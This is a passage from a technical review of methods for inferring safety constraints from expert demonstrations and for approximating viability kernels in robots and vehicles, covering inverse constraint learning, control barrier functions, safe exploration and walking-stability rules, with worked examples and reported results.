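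For future work, Qadri and colleagues propose a third approach, which is to collect demonstrations on systems with different dynamics, learn a constraint for each system, and forbid only the states that every constraint forbids. This intersection should approximate the failure set, because a state outside the failure set is unlikely to make failure unavoidable for every system.

For cars that differ only in their brakes, the intersection is the tube of the car with the best brakes. Even if that car could brake at 20 metres per second squared, a crash at top speed would be unavoidable within 22.5 metres of the wall, so the intersection would still be larger than the failure set. That is acceptable, by the same argument as for the moderately agile system, as long as the intersection contains the failure set and lies inside the new vehicle's tube. A planner with enough look-ahead can then work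 out the rest of that tube. One demonstrated vehicle that can do everything the new one can is enough, provided that its tube was learned correctly.

Intersecting the learned tubes makes it less likely that a safe state is forbidden, but more likely that part of the obstacle is permitted, because the intersection forbids a state only if every learned constraint does. Suppose there are five vehicles, and each learned constraint has a 20% chance of forbidding a particular safe state and a 2% chance of permitting a particular piece of the obstacle. If the errors are independent, the intersection has a 0.03% chance of forbidding the safe state and a 9.6% chance of permitting the piece of the obstacle. The reduction in lost safe behavior would probably be smaller in practice, because experts in different vehicles tend to skip the same out-of-the-way places.

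## Settling the cases that demonstrations leave open

The three drivers' recordings cannot show whether it is safe to combine four minutes of speeding with four minutes of close following. To decide such a case, the learner needs either new evidence or an extra assumption, for example that the experts were as efficient as the rules allowed or that similar states are equally safe. A correct assumption lets the learner permit safe behavior that a cautious default would forbid, but a false one can make it forbid too much, permit too much, or both.

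### Imagining runs that would have earned more

The rejected runs of Chou, Berenson and Ozay prove that something is unsafe, but computing them requires an exact model of the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues learn the model instead. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, is offline, which means that the constraint learner works from stored recordings and never practices. It needs the reward and a set of expert runs. A neural network first learns from the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. The method then invents alternatives to what the expert did:

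1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random noise to the expert's actions, in 64 different ways.
3. Use the learned dynamics to predict where each altered sequence leads, and where the expert's own actions lead.
4. Add up the reward of each predicted run, plus an estimate of what could still be earned after the last step.
5. Keep the altered runs that beat the expert's and treat them as unsafe.

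The estimate in step 4 matters because a robot that sprints for 24 steps and then falls over would otherwise look like an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert's run is the best of all safe runs and both the dynamics and the estimate are exact, every altered run they keep must break the constraint somewhere, like the earlier rejected runs.

As before, the proof doesn't identify which step is unsafe, but Counterfactual KKT puts pressure on the whole run. Let *c* be the learned score of a step, with positive scores forbidden, and let *c̄* be the average score over an imagined run. The run adds

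$$\max(m - \bar c,\, 0)^2$$

to the loss, where the margin *m* is 1 in the robot tasks. A run with an average score of 0.4 adds 0.36, and a run with an average above 1 adds nothing. Training can therefore raise the scores of safe steps along with those of the steps that broke the rule.

Zhang and colleagues checked the imagined runs against the true constraints on five simulated robot tasks. Of the runs they kept, 92% to 100% contained a violation, and 75% to 100% of individual states were violations. The violations often came late. At the first step on HalfCheetah, none of the imagined runs had crossed the limit on running backwards, but 83% were beyond it by the last step.

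### Finding where the constraint held the expert back

The other half of the method uses only what the expert did. If a walker trying to take the shortest path follows the curve of a pond's shore, something must be keeping them out of the water. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this mathematically by stating that, at the best permitted run, the constraint exactly balances any remaining pull toward higher reward.

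For a recorded step from state *s* to *s*′ with action *a*, the loss is

$$\big\|\nabla_{s,a}\big[-r + \lambda c + \nu^{\top}(\hat f - s')\big]\big\|^2 + 10\max(c,0)^2 + 0.01\,(\lambda c)^2 + 0.1\,|c|.$$

Here *r* is the reward, *f̂* is the predicted next state, λ is the strength of the constraint's push, and ν accounts for how the dynamics limit the expert.

The first term is small when these forces balance. If the expert passed up reward that the dynamics allowed, the score has to rise in the direction the expert avoided. The second term penalizes the network for forbidding anything the expert did.

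The third term is small if the step lies on the boundary, where *c* is zero, or if the constraint's multiplier λ is near zero. The method computes λ from the score, and λ is 50 on the boundary and less than 1 at a score of −5. A step well inside the permitted region therefore can't explain a detour.

The last term pulls the scores of the expert's steps toward zero, which keeps the boundary close to the demonstrations. Without it, the network could give all those steps very negative scores and permit a wide area around them. On all five tasks, removing this term from a simplified version of the method increased the share of behavior that the constraint permitted.

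The exact KKT conditions link all the steps of a run. Training on them produced numerical failures on two robot tasks and very low rewards on the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an approximation that checks each step separately.

### How much the learned constraints permit

Zhang and colleagues also trained constraints with each half of the loss alone. They applied these constraints to a benchmark set of 200,000 steps from other policies, many of which broke the rules, and measured the share that each constraint permitted. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives a lower bound on the share of truly permitted steps that the full method forbade.

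| Task | Truly permitted | Imagined runs only | KKT terms only | Full method | Least possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77.4% | 0% | 99.2% | 68.1% | 12% |
| Ant, joint-speed limit | 63.2% | 0% | 89.0% | 52.8% | 16% |
| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 45.3% | 0% | 58.6% | 24.1% | 47% |
| HalfCheetah, position limit | 51.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 30% |
| Walker, speed limit | 25.9% | 0% | 69.2% | 20.3% | 22% |

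With the imagined runs alone, the constraint forbids everything, because no term in the loss keeps scores down. The KKT terms alone usually permit too much, since they apply only to the expert's own steps. On the Walker task, at least 63% of what they permitted was against the rules. The full method missed the true share by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 53 and 23 for the two parts used separately.

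The full method still permitted less than the true constraint on every task. If it also permitted some forbidden steps, the actual losses are larger than the last column shows, because each of those steps offsets a permitted step that it wrongly forbade. That probably happened often on Hopper, where the score ranked a permitted step above a forbidden one only 60% of the time. On HalfCheetah, the score did so 99% of the time, so the error there was almost entirely lost behavior.

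Some of this loss may be justified, because the labels mark a step as unsafe only if it already breaks the rule. A robot running backwards at full speed just short of the limit may be unable to stop in time, so its state may already be outside the viability kernel.

Violation counts alone would have been misleading. Under the constraint that forbade everything, the HalfCheetah and Walker agents had no violations, but they earned total rewards of −3 and −6. Under the full method, they earned 2,338 and 410, with 54 and 74 violations per 1,000 steps.

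Zhang and colleagues mainly compared Counterfactual KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier offline method that learns from expert runs plus a stock of other runs, some of them unsafe. Counterfactual KKT reduced violations on all five tasks, by 35% to 97%. On the Ant speed limit, for example, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps, while the reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint without unsafe data, but they used the benchmark's unsafe runs, filtered by the learned constraint, to train the final policies.

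They also tested the method in four mazes, where they measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions as a share of the area covered by either. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE, an imitation method they adapted to output a constraint. They always marked the 15% of the maze with the highest scores as unsafe, so the overlap doesn't show how much each method would forbid with its own cut-off. If the true region also covered 15%, an overlap of 0.71 would mean that 17% of the forbidden area was safe and 17% of the unsafe area was permitted.

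When a planner used the maps to find routes, 4% to 9% of its steps were violations, compared with 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Even with the true map, up to 6% were violations, because the controller cut corners on the routes.

### When the expert or the model is wrong

When experts are inefficient, safe improvements on their behavior look forbidden, as happened with the careful drivers. Zhang and colleagues' simplest experiment shows how far this can shift a boundary. They assumed the form of the constraint was known and estimated a single number from one expert run, using the KKT conditions and a learned model of the dynamics. The true limit was at position −3 for both HalfCheetah and Ant.

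| Robot | Zhang and colleagues' limit | Error | ICSDICE's limit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −2.98 | forbids 0.02 safe units | −1.23 | forbids 1.77 safe units |
| Ant | −2.05 | forbids 0.95 safe units | −3.99 | permits 0.99 unsafe units |

The Ant demonstrations satisfied the KKT conditions less closely, which suggests that the expert was further from optimal.

Errors in the learned dynamics can shift the boundary too. For constraints of known form, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the error in the estimated limit grows at most roughly in proportion to the error in the learned dynamics. The result holds only for small errors and doesn't cover the neural-network version.

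The imagined runs are likely to contain large errors, because the model was trained only on the expert's behavior. The random noise pushes more than 60% of the altered actions to the maximum or minimum the robot allows, which the expert may rarely have used. If the model underestimates how long a safe detour across grass takes, the method wrongly treats the grass as forbidden. The method can also miss a real danger, because it discards the run that would have revealed it if the model overestimates how long a dangerous shortcut takes.

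The method is also sensitive to errors in the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned approximation, violations on Ant's joint-speed task rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Training the approximation to match the slopes of the true reward reduced violations to 67, but this requires knowing the true reward.

### Choosing how sure the learner must be

Counterfactual KKT returns a single boundary, with no indication of how uncertain it is. A Bayesian learner instead keeps a probability distribution over constraints. It starts with a prior and gives more weight to the constraints that make the demonstrations more likely. The user can then ask for a boundary that is at least as strict as the true one with, say, 90% confidence.

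Suppose a learner assumes that stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and estimates that a car at 30 metres per second needs about 60 metres to stop, with a standard deviation of 25 metres. The true figure is 56.25 metres. The learner must set the limit at a distance that it estimates has a 90% chance of being enough. More demonstrations might reduce the standard deviation to 5 metres.

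| Required confidence | Limit with few demonstrations | Error | Limit with many demonstrations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47 m | 2.3% overreach | 57 m | 0.3% lost |
| 50% | 60 m | 1.0% lost | 60 m | 1.0% lost |
| 70% | 73 m | 4.3% lost | 63 m | 1.6% lost |
| 90% | 92 m | 9.1% lost | 66 m | 2.6% lost |

Higher confidence moves the boundary away from the wall, but costs less safe behavior when there are more demonstrations.

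*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind for neural networks. For each run, the network outputs a Beta distribution describing the learner's uncertainty about the share of people who would judge the run safe. The constraint then uses a lower bound that the true share exceeds with the chosen confidence. With a uniform prior and 90% confidence, the bound is 46% if two demonstrations resemble the run and nothing counts against it, and 79% if there are nine such demonstrations.

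In tests on a simulated two-legged walker with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% reduced both violations and reward. Only the reward from runs without violations was counted, so the drop probably reflects lost safe behavior, but the tests did not directly measure how much safe behavior the constraints forbade.

The method also helps users decide whether they have enough demonstrations. If the policy earns less reward than the user needs at the chosen confidence, the user can collect more demonstrations. At 80% confidence, the walker's reward rose as the number of demonstrations grew from 100 to 300. But a low reward could also mean the true constraint is strict, in which case more demonstrations won't help.

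Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues expected 70% confidence in a learned constraint to keep the violation rate below 30%, and it did in four of their five simulated robot tasks. But that confidence level doesn't guarantee a violation rate below 30%, because if the constraint is too lax, which can happen 30% of the time, the policy may break the true rule in every run.

The stated confidence also depends on how the learner models the expert. If the learner wrongly assumes that the careful drivers are efficient, it will infer that stopping requires about 150 metres. Requiring more confidence would then only push the boundary further out.

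The distribution over possible constraints can also guide what evidence to collect next. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* samples from it to choose which demonstrations to request. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) instead uses people's rankings of groups of demonstrations, including how strongly they prefer one group to another.

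### Assuming that safety follows a pattern

Papadopoulos and Vouros assume that states are more likely to be safe if they resemble demonstrated ones. Their Q-learning method estimates the long-term value of each action without producing an explicit constraint. In states unlike the demonstrations, it limits that value to roughly what the expert could expect from the most similar demonstrated state. It also adds a penalty of log φ(*s*), where φ(*s*) is the estimated probability that state *s* belongs with the demonstrations. The penalty is 0.7 at a probability of 50% and 4.6 at 1%.

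A high enough reward can outweigh this penalty, which is dangerous because a state one step over a cliff edge can look much like a safe one.

Papadopoulos and Vouros trained the method on 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. They report reward and safety cost. These measures don't separate wrongly forbidden behavior from wrongly permitted behavior, but the human results help readers interpret them.

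| Task | Reward, no constraint | Cost, no constraint | Reward, their method | Cost, their method | Reward, human (cost 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 | 49 | 5.3 | 34 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 | 392 | 27.1 | 29 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 | 299 | −3.8 | 70 | 14.1 |
| Push a box | 1.5 | 245 | −0.6 | 57 | 7.5 |

On three of the tasks, the humans earned more reward than the learned policy without violating any safety constraints. The policy was unsafe and also earned well below what is possible with safe behavior.

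Cho and colleagues assume instead that the rule is simple. They write constraints in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until", and search for them with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters candidate formulas. A formula scores higher the more of the learner's own runs it rejects, but scores zero if it rejects even one demonstration. Longer formulas lose points, which makes the search less likely to produce a formula with an exception for every untried run. If the true rule is complicated, this penalty can lead the search to a simpler formula that is wrong.

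In one task, a robot had to stay more than 0.2 units from red regions at all times and more than 0.25 from blue ones until it reached green. In one example, the learned formula had the right structure but set the distances at 0.205 and 0.267, which forbade narrow strips of safe space. Policies that obeyed it broke the true rule in 1.3% of runs. Another task required visiting red, green and blue in that order, and the learned formula allowed violations in 18.5% of runs. Cho and colleagues report violation rates and rewards but not how much safe behavior the formulas forbid. They do print the formulas, so readers can at least compare the learned limits with the true ones.

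Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) assume in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* that experts differ in their preferences but share the same prohibitions. Some of their simulated walkers preferred grass and others rocks, and none could enter water. The learner received their runs mixed together and unlabeled. It sorted the runs into groups, estimated each group's preferences and then marked unvisited tiles as forbidden one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry's greedy search does. The designer must supply the terrain features and the number of groups.

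Shah and colleagues report that, on average over 50 trials, the method wrongly forbade 2.1% of the safe tiles and missed 4.5% of the forbidden ones. The forbidden tiles were water and covered about an eighth of the grid, so less than 1% of the tiles the method permitted were unsafe. The wrongly forbidden tiles lay where neither kind of walker had reason to go.

Sorting the walkers into groups made little difference to these errors. A version that treated them all as having the same preferences wrongly forbade 2.2% of the safe tiles and missed 6.5% of the forbidden ones. The results varied far more between trials than between the two versions.

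The stopping threshold had a clearer effect. The highest threshold that Shah and colleagues tried produced the fewest false prohibitions. Their chart shows only false prohibitions, though, and a learner could avoid those entirely by forbidding nothing.

### Watching a safety filter correct an action

Most of these methods have to guess whether an expert avoided something by choice or because of a rule. Nguyen and colleagues remove the need to guess by using robots that are given their teammate's intended action. Because a safety filter changes that action as little as possible, the observing robot can infer the obstacle's direction from the change, and its distance from how quickly the filter lets the teammate approach.

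Suppose a robot intends to roll one metre forward, but its filter lets it move only 0.28 metres. The obstacle has a known radius of 1 metre, and *D* is the distance to its center. The filter requires *D*² − 1, which measures how far the robot is from danger, to keep at least 80% of its value at each step. If the filter is the only thing holding the robot back, then

$$(D - 0.28)^2 - 1 = 0.8\,(D^2 - 1),$$

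which gives *D* = 3 metres. A single observation is enough.

For this calculation, the observer must know the intended action, the form of the constraint and the filter's settings. The constraint must also be affecting the action at that moment, since an obstacle that the robot never approaches doesn't change what it does. If something else slows the robot, the observer may infer an obstacle that isn't there. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ignore changes that the robots' formation could have caused, and pause the inference whenever a speed limit is active.

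In 100 simulated runs with two robots, the method found 90% of the obstacles and reported no false ones. A method that searched for an obstacle position that would reproduce the filtered action found 80%, but reported an average of 7.4 false obstacles per run. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the filter with one that acted only at the edge of an obstacle, their own method found 19%, because the second robot had often crashed before the first one reacted.

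### Expanding the safe set by trial

A system can also test untried behavior itself, if it starts with something known to be safe and expands from there in small steps. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), works this way. It assumes that the safety margin changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between two choices. If *g*(*x*) is the lowest plausible margin at a tested choice *x*, then another choice *x*′ counts as safe when

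$$g(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0.$$

The system tries choices that meet this condition, measures their margins and uses the results to approve more.

In this way, the car can recover the safe behaviour missing from the careful drivers' demonstrations. In its first trial at 30 metres per second, it brakes fully at 150 metres, where those drivers began to brake gently, and stops with 93.75 metres to spare. On an even road, braking one metre later reduces the margin by one metre, so *L* is 1. That one trial therefore shows that the car can wait until 56.25 metres, the true limit.

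A more cautious engineer might set *L* to 2. The car can then brake at most 46.9 metres later in the next trial, and each trial halves the remaining margin. After five more trials, it stops within three metres of the wall. The stricter assumption mainly takes more time here, but one that is too weak can cause a crash. If there is ice 80 metres from the wall, a small delay in braking could reduce the margin by far more than *L* allows for.

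The rule can't approve a safe region on the far side of an unsafe one. Suppose an unsafe point *u* lies on the straight line between a tested choice *x* and a safe choice *x*′. The margin at *u* is negative, so the margin at *x* is less than *L* times the distance from *x* to *u*. It is also less than *L* times the longer distance from *x* to *x*′, so the condition fails. Every newly approved choice is connected to the starting set by a path of safe choices, so a separate safe region stays lost however many trials the system runs.

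This applies even when nothing physically prevents the system from reaching the other region. An engineer tuning a controller can enter any setting directly, but SafeOpt won't try safe settings that are separated from the starting group by unsafe ones, so it may never try the best setting.

A mobile robot has to reach a state before it can test it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore require a safe route to each new state and back. This requirement keeps a rover out of pits it can't climb out of. It also keeps the rover out of a valley where it could stay safe forever but not return, even though that valley belongs to the viability kernel.

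If a river separates the rover from a safe far bank, leaving that bank out of the approved states doesn't affect tasks that start on the near side, since the rover couldn't have crossed anyway. But a rover that starts on the far bank has no approved states. One safe demonstration there would give it a second starting set, from which it could explore in the same way.

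## Computed and rule-of-thumb approximations of the viability kernel

A learner that has only safe demonstrations must guess both which states are harmful and which states lead to them. Engineers who already know the failure set need to work out only the viability kernel, the set of states from which the system can still avoid failure. For small systems, they can compute the kernel and compare it with the boundary they use in practice. Researchers have made such comparisons for old rules about walking robots, safety filters trained on expert runs, and several newer methods for estimating the kernel from data.

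### Rules for keeping a walking robot upright

Many walking robots plan their motion using the zero-moment point, the point under the foot where the ground's push, treated as a single force, has no tendency to tip the foot over. The foot stays flat as long as this point lies inside the area enclosed by the feet on the ground, so the rule is to plan only motions that keep it there.

The rule prevents the foot from tipping, which is not the same as preventing the robot from falling. It forbids rolling over the toes, which people do at every step, and it leaves a robot on stilts no permitted area. It can also permit states in which the robot can no longer avoid falling. After a hard shove, for example, a robot can keep its foot flat while its body moves too far ahead for any step to catch it.

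Capture points, which are places where a robot can step and then come to a stop, deal more directly with falling. In *Controllability and viability*, Zaytsev and Ruina (2013) credit Jerry Pratt with the idea of a capture region, which they describe as all the places where a robot in a given state can step and then stop completely within a set number of steps. A designer who counts a state as safe only when the robot can stop within one or two steps approximates the viability kernel from the inside. This approximation leaves out states in which the robot needs more steps to stop, or could walk forever without being able to stop.

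A short-sighted rule may leave out very little of the viability kernel. *The Boundaries of Walking Stability* (Zaytsev, Wolfslag and Ruina, 2018) compares the states from which a two-legged robot can avoid falling with those from which it can reach a given target state. In the paper's simple models, a robot that can avoid falling can usually also reach the target in two steps. This result counts against any general claim that short-sighted rules exclude most of the kernel.

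A standard simplified model gives a rough idea of the percentages. The body is a point mass that stays 1 metre above the ground, at a horizontal distance *x* from the middle of the foot and with speed *v*. The foot is 20 centimetres long, and the robot can take steps of up to 0.6 metres, each lasting 0.4 seconds. Whether it can recover depends on a single number:

$$\xi = x + \frac{v}{\omega}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/h} \approx 3.13 \text{ per second},$$

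where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* the height of the mass. If ξ lies under the foot, the robot can stop without stepping. Otherwise ξ moves away from the foot exponentially, and the robot has to step after it. Working backwards from a standstill, the robot can stop within *N* steps when

$$|\xi| \le 0.1 + 0.6\,(q + q^2 + \dots + q^N), \qquad q = e^{-0.4\,\omega} \approx 0.286.$$

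The table applies this to a robot that someone pushes while its body is directly above the middle of its foot.

| Steps the rule allows for stopping | Fastest push that counts as safe | Lost safe behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 m/s | 71% |
| One | 0.85 m/s | 20% |
| Two | 1.00 m/s | 6% |
| Three | 1.05 m/s | 2% |
| Any number | 1.06 m/s | 0% |

Each further step adds only 29% as much as the step before, because the body keeps accelerating while the leg swings. A robot that steps faster therefore has a larger kernel, and the two-step rule loses a larger share of it. If a step takes 0.25 seconds, the kernel extends to pushes of 1.9 metres per second, and the rule loses 17%.

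Research on walking has often used a narrower standard than any of these. According to *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, most studies of simple walking and running models have focused on the basin of attraction of a passive gait, the set of states from which the model returns to its regular stride by itself. It leaves out every state from which the model can avoid falling only through a deliberate correction. Patil, Dingwell and Cusumano (2022) instead identified the viability kernel of such a model in *Viability, task switching, and fall avoidance of the simplest dynamic walker*. They had earlier found a connection between the corrections a walker makes to hold a goal, such as a steady speed, and its ability to survive large disturbances.

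### Control barrier functions

Outside walking, engineers often describe a safe set with a *control barrier function*. This is a function *B* of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. In every state of the set, and slightly beyond it, some available action *u* must satisfy

$$\dot B(s,u) + \alpha(B(s)) \ge 0.$$

Here *Ḃ* is the rate at which *B* changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality allows *B* to fall while it is large but not once it reaches zero, so a system that satisfies it never leaves the set. A safety filter can test each action against this inequality.

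For the car and the wall, the true limit gives *B* = *d* − *v*²/16. With braking *a* and α(*B*) = γ*B*, the inequality becomes

$$a \ge 8\left(1 - \frac{\gamma B}{v}\right).$$

At the limit, *B* is zero and the car must brake fully, at 8 metres per second squared. The formula *B* = *d* − *v*²/20, taken from a car with better brakes, fails the test because it would require braking at 10. The careful drivers' formula, *B* = *d* − *v*²/6, passes because it never requires braking at more than 3. A function that passes everywhere therefore never counts an unsafe state as safe, though it may exclude some safe behavior.

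Even a perfect barrier, which excludes no viable state, can make the filter forbid safe actions if γ is small. With γ = 0.2 per second, the inequality lets *B* shrink by at most a fifth of its current value per second. A car that is 100 metres from the wall at 30 metres per second must then already brake at 5.7 metres per second squared, although it has almost 44 metres to spare. A car that starts 150 metres away at top speed needs at least 22.7 seconds to come within a metre of the wall, while the best safe policy reaches the wall in under 7.

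### Barriers learned from experts

Barriers are hard to calculate for complicated systems, so researchers train neural networks to approximate them. Training requires both safe and unsafe states, but expert demonstrations contain only safe ones. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* describes how Robey and colleagues handled this in 2020. They built a region around the experts' states, sampled points around its edge, labelled those points unsafe and trained the barrier on both kinds of state. The certified set can't extend far beyond the data, because the sampled points are labelled unsafe whether or not they are dangerous. A follow-up method, ROCBF, skips the extra sampling and treats the edge of the demonstrated region itself as unsafe. ROCBF is the competing method in the test with the round obstacle.

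Certification also makes the set depend on the data, because training checks the inequality only at sample points. Extending it to the states in between requires a bound on how quickly its terms can change, and a stricter version of the inequality must hold at a dense set of points.

The 2025 method instead uses a version of the constraint game to find unsafe states. The learner's policy combines the current filter with a known reference controller that does the task without regard for safety. Like the ideal learner in Qadri and colleagues' theorem, the method needs demonstrations that cover the safe space. The table compares the method with ROCBF and with a barrier trained on true labels.

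| Task | ROCBF: success / collisions | Inferred constraint: success / collisions | True labels: success / collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 95.0% / 5.0% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 99.4% / 0.6% |
| Car around an obstacle | 6.4% / 69.3% | 97.6% / 1.8% | 99.6% / 0.3% |
| Quadrotor | 0.0% / 75.0% | 77.2% / 17.1% | 98.0% / 1.5% |

ROCBF is meant to be conservative, but it had more collisions than the less restrictive method on all three tasks. On the pendulum, it misclassified states near the center of the safe region as boundary states and labelled them unsafe, yet some of its runs still entered the failure set.

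Half of the inferred constraint's shortfall in success rate on the quadrotor came from picking actions from a coarse grid during training, which the method did to avoid retraining the barrier in every round. Retraining it every round raised success to 87.6% and reduced collisions to 9.3%, but increased training time by about 25%.

Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues (2023), in *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, trained a barrier for a quadcopter with a four-dimensional state, then corrected it on a grid by removing states from which the quadcopter could not stay in the set labelled safe. The learned barrier had labelled 31.5% of the grid safe, but only 21.7% remained after the correction, so 31% of the states it had labelled safe were not safe by this test.

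Of 1,000 test runs that began inside the learned set with the safety filter on, 66% became unsafe. The test was deliberately hard, since every run would have failed without a filter. The share that became unsafe fell to 2% after the full correction and to 4.4% after a correction that needs less computation because it re-examines only the states near the boundary. Neither correction can restore safe states that the learned barrier left out, so the comparison doesn't measure lost safe behavior.

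A barrier's test results also depend on the controller it restrains. On a six-dimensional quadcopter, the same learned barrier let 2.3% of runs become unsafe with one controller and 57.3% with another. If a controller rarely approaches the misplaced part of the boundary, testing with that controller won't reveal the error.

### Why the system must be able to stay inside the set

A set that contains only viable states may still be useless to a filter. Suppose an approximation of the car's kernel leaves out the states between 60 and 70 metres from the wall at more than 10 metres per second. It has no overreach and loses only 5% of the kernel. But a car that is 100 metres from the wall and moving at 30 metres per second will still be doing 20 metres per second at 70 metres, even under full braking. The filter then has no permitted action, although the car isn't in danger.

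To be useful for control, the set must be a viability domain, which control theorists call *control invariant*. Running the deletion procedure on the approximation itself produces such a set. In this example, that also removes the states from which the car can't slow to 10 metres per second before the 70-metre mark, raising the total loss from 5% to 16%. A reported loss for a set without this property may therefore understate how much safe behavior a controller has to give up.

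### How a grid can err in both directions

The reference kernels in these comparisons are usually computed on a grid, which introduces its own errors. After one step the system seldom lands exactly on a grid point, so the computer has to round or interpolate.

The car example shows how rounding can cause errors. Suppose the driver chooses a braking strength once a second, and the computer stores distances only at multiples of 5 metres. A car 15 metres from the obstacle and moving at 16 metres per second cannot avoid a crash, because it needs 16 metres to stop. After one second of full braking, it is 3 metres away and moving at 8 metres per second. The computer rounds the 3 metres to 5, from where the car could still stop, and so marks the original state as safe. If it stores distances at multiples of 17 metres instead, the error can go the other way. A car 17 metres away at 16 metres per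 second can stop, but after one second of full braking it is 5 metres away, which the computer rounds to zero. It therefore records a crash and removes a safe state.

Tabbara and colleagues point out that, for this reason, a computed kernel may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the true one. They therefore work with whole cells instead of points. For each cell and action, they compute every cell the system could reach. Assuming the worst of these outcomes gives a set that is certainly safe, and assuming the best gives a set outside which failure is certain. The cells between the two sets remain undecided.

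In one test, a car moving at constant speed had to stay inside a square and avoid a round obstacle. Of 1,728,000 cells, the method certified 973,616 as safe and 464,032 as doomed, leaving 17% undecided. Forbidding the undecided cells avoids overreach and loses between 0% and 23% of the kernel.

Splitting the undecided cells narrows the range but uses a lot of memory. In tests that also required reaching a target, the method classified 88% to 98% of the volume for systems with two to four dimensions. For a five-dimensional bicycle model, it had classified 11.5% when the computer ran out of memory.

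### Finding the edge by optimal control

A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. *VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) computes only points on the kernel's boundary instead of filling the whole space. For the car, this means fixing a distance, such as 36 metres, and finding the highest speed from which it can still stop within that distance, which is 24 metres per second.

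Their method does the same for robot arms. It fixes the joint angles and their direction of motion, then finds the highest speed from which the arm can stop within its limits. If the motors are strong enough to hold the arm still in any position, every lower speed in that direction is also safe, because the arm can follow the same path more slowly. A neural network then learns the highest safe speed for every position and direction.

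La Rocca and colleagues tested the method on pendulums with one, two and three joints. Each joint could turn at up to 10 radians per second. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the learned speed limit. The comparison method, active learning, tests starting states one at a time, mostly those for which its predictions are least certain.

| Dimensions of the state | VBOC | Active learning |
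|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s |
| 4 | 0.08 rad/s | 0.27 rad/s |
| 6 | 0.18 rad/s | 0.37 rad/s |

These errors can go in either direction, so the network may set the limit too low in one position and too high in another. An error of a given size also changes the set's volume by a larger proportion in higher dimensions. If the true limit for three joints were 5 radians per second in every direction and the network set it 0.18 radians per second too low everywhere, the set would lose about 10% of its volume.

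The theory guarantees that the computed training points lie on the boundary if the planning horizon is long enough, but the network's boundary may be wrong between those points. La Rocca and colleagues acknowledge that the learned set is only approximately control invariant, so a controller that relies on it has no strict safety guarantee.

### A guaranteed inner approximation from flight data

VBOC needs an exact model of the robot. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model with recorded motion and a Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how much the effect of a control can change from one state to another. If a brake test 60 metres from the wall shows a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, and that deceleration changes by at most 0.05 per metre, the brakes can slow the car by at least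 5 metres per second squared at the wall.

In general, each record *i* consists of a state *x*ᵢ, a control and the resulting velocity *v*ᵢ, here meaning the rate at which the whole state changes. Let *p* be the direction in which the safety margin grows. The method estimates how fast the system can move in that direction from a state *x* as

$$\hat H(x,p) = \max_i \big[\, p^{\top} v_i - L\,\|x - x_i\|\,\|p\| \,\big].$$

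The subtraction gives the lowest value that each record allows, and the maximum selects the highest of these. If *L* is large enough, the estimate never exceeds the true value, so the resulting safe set lies inside the true one. An overly large *L* or a lack of nearby records makes the set smaller.

The method also ensures that the system can stay in the set. It starts from a region where a backup controller can keep the system indefinitely, and adds only states from which the system can safely return to that region.

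Choi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated tiltrotor aircraft. Each round of short flights stayed inside the current safe set and supplied data for enlarging it. After 20 rounds, no flight had become unsafe, and the set covered 51.6% of the true safe volume, a loss of 48.4% with no overreach. That volume includes only states from which the aircraft can return to the backup region, so the loss measured against the full viability kernel could be larger.

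### Learning from failures

Another approach gives up the guarantee and lets the system fail while it learns. Heim and colleagues propose measuring a state's safety by the number of actions that keep the system viable or, when actions are continuous, by the size of the set of those actions. In the spaceship example, this measure is 1 in state 3 and 0 in state 4. The pilot can therefore tell from a low value that the ship is close to leaving the kernel.

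The system learns the measure by trying actions. An action that causes a crash gets the value 0, and any other action gets the current estimate for the state it leads to. With unlimited random trials, the zeros spread backwards from the crashes until every doomed action has the value 0, much as the deletion procedure removes doomed states pass by pass.

To be sure of recovering the whole kernel, the learner has to start with estimates that are too high. If it starts too low, it may assign 0 to a safe action. But high estimates make it more likely to try dangerous actions, so Heim and colleagues compromise by keeping two sets, a cautious one for choosing actions and an optimistic one for updating the estimates. This version is not guaranteed to find the true measure.

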